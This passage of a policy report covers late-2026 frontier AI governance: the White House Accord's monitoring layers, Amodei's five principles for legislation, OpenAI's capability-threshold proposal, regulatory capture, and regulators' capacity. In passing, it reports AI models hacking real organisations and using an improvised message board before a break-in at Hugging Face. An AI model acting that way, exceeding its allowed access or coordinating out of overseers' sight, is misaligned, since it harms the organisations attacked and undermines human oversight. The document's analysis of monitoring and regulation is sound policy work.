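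The White House Accord followed on 29 September, after a summer in which models from several companies had hacked real organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers, which require each company to:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack into systems;
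2. give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems;
3. have an independent outsider assess the same controls;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee these teams and receive their reports.

The second layer might have helped OpenAI in July, because a team assigned to check the monitoring could have noticed that it didn't cover the hacking tests. The first layer applies during training, so it would also have covered the unreleased research model.

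But all four layers concern whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so a company could comply by setting weak controls and confirming that they work. The layers don't specify which capabilities require stronger protection or how strong that protection must be, and nobody outside the company gets the power to stop a model. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary.

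The accord mentions future laws or regulations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord's signers and supporters already disagreed about whether any were necessary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as evidence that the companies were taking responsibility for safety.

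### Amodei's five principles

Amodei had already argued for a slowdown earlier that month. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November with five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, describes what they would involve:

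- **Risk assessment:** a company would assess every frontier model when it began training or internal use, and not just before release.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangerous capabilities. The government could block a release or a training run.
- **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders would work inside each company, as bank examiners do.
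- **A speed limit:** a company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- **Pacing:** a qualified agency would hold back any model that had passed a capability threshold without matching safety and security.

The last principle would legally require companies to pair risk indicators with mitigation thresholds. An agency would have to approve a company's safety case, and the company would have to stop training if the case failed. Parekh calls the combination of blocking powers and thresholds something close to a licence to train, since the agency could stop a run without showing that disaster was imminent.

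In September, Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for research on capabilities. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its model safer. Under a computing limit, a company with excellent protections would have to slow down as much as a careless one. But officials can measure computing power much more easily than a model's ability to hack. A law that named a test could go out of date as quickly as the 60% threshold on Cybench, so an agency would need the authority to replace its tests without new legislation.

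The speed limit has a similar difficulty. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Two weeks is short compared with the time companies have needed to notice problems. OpenAI's staff saw models using an improvised message board more than a month before the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its own incidents. A wait helps only if evaluators use it to examine the model, so the law would also have to specify what they must finish before the wait ends.

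Anthropic's earlier plan for legislation would require companies to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. To stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator, the plan included a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. That system would also make it harder for a company to meet a risk limit by choosing experts who give low estimates.

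Anthropic has said that one careful company can't solve the problem by pausing while its rivals continue. A legal threshold would address this, at least within one country, because it would apply to every company there. The case for Anthropic's weaker voluntary commitments therefore depends partly on whether it can persuade governments to adopt stronger requirements.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

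*People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, proposes limits, rising over time, on how capable AI becomes relative to people. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. The burden of proof would be on the developer, as it is in a safety case, and would apply while the developer was still making its models more capable.

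OpenAI suggests perplexity, which is calculated from training loss, as one way to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Testers don't need clever prompts to measure it, but like loss, it is a poor measure of any single skill, such as hacking. OpenAI would use it alongside other tests.

A company could still use a perplexity threshold as an alarm for when to look more closely. But the threshold can't establish that people can monitor the model, which is the first thing OpenAI wants developers to show. Someone would have to design a separate test for that, set the passing score, and judge the evidence. Parekh notes that OpenAI's proposal includes no government role, waiting period or enforcement. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) dismisses it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

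That is a little harsh, since a draft that establishes who has to prove what is useful even before anyone has chosen the numbers. But the companies would have to agree on the numbers while some were close to the threshold and others were far behind, and those close to it would want it set higher. Agreeing on a number would be easier before any company knew whether its next model would exceed it.

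### Who would benefit from stricter rules?

Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's calls for regulation had led critics to accuse it of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. A large company can pay for evaluators and lawyers, and withstand months of delay, more easily than a small one. If it helps write the rules, it may favour ones its competitors can't meet.

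Opponents of self-regulation share some of this suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and objects to giving its chief executive so much power over the outcome. He sees this as a reason for outsiders to regulate the industry, whereas Sacks was content with an accord under which the companies largely regulate themselves.

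How much a rule protects the leading companies from competition depends on its design. California's revenue limit exempts small developers from the main duties, and a capability threshold has no effect on a company whose models are far below it. Companies just behind the leaders are more likely to be disadvantaged. If a threshold came into force after two companies had passed it, a third might have to spend a year on security work that the first two never had to do. To be fair to all three, the law would have to apply to models already in use.

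If a pairing required strong security for the weights of models above a certain threshold, it would in effect ban publishing the most capable models, because developers cannot secure weights they publish. Such a ban might be justified, since nobody can withdraw published weights, but lawmakers should debate it openly rather than impose it as a side effect.

Regulatory capture is harder to detect when the rules are secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group in Washington, said of the unpublished August framework, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears too much regulation rather than too little, criticized the framework as a licensing regime created behind closed doors.

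Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. That conflicts with the administration's efforts to curtail state AI laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation for 2027. Any bill would still need the president's signature.

### Can regulators do the job?

Even when a threshold is well designed, someone has to check whether a model has crossed it. Under the August framework, US officials have 30 days to examine an entire model. By comparison, METR's "relatively lightweight" review of one section of Anthropic's August report came out 67 days after the report did.

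Closer supervision would take many more people. METR has six people at Anthropic. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, so supervising each on the same scale would take 72 specialists. These specialists would need to understand both how developers train models and how criminals or terrorists might use them. AI companies want to hire the same people and can usually pay them more than a government can.

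A short-staffed regulator could repeat only the tests that might change the verdict, as the reviewer did in the hypothetical chatbot example. But that reviewer also had to see the live product's settings, so this approach requires access to the company's systems. California receives summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models. The European Commission can demand more, including access to the model.

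Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the federal review covers. Intelligence agencies have some of the necessary experts, but they are used to working in secret. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency that people can see and question. Such an agency could publish its thresholds and explain its decisions, but it would first have to recruit people who can tell a good safety case from a bad one.
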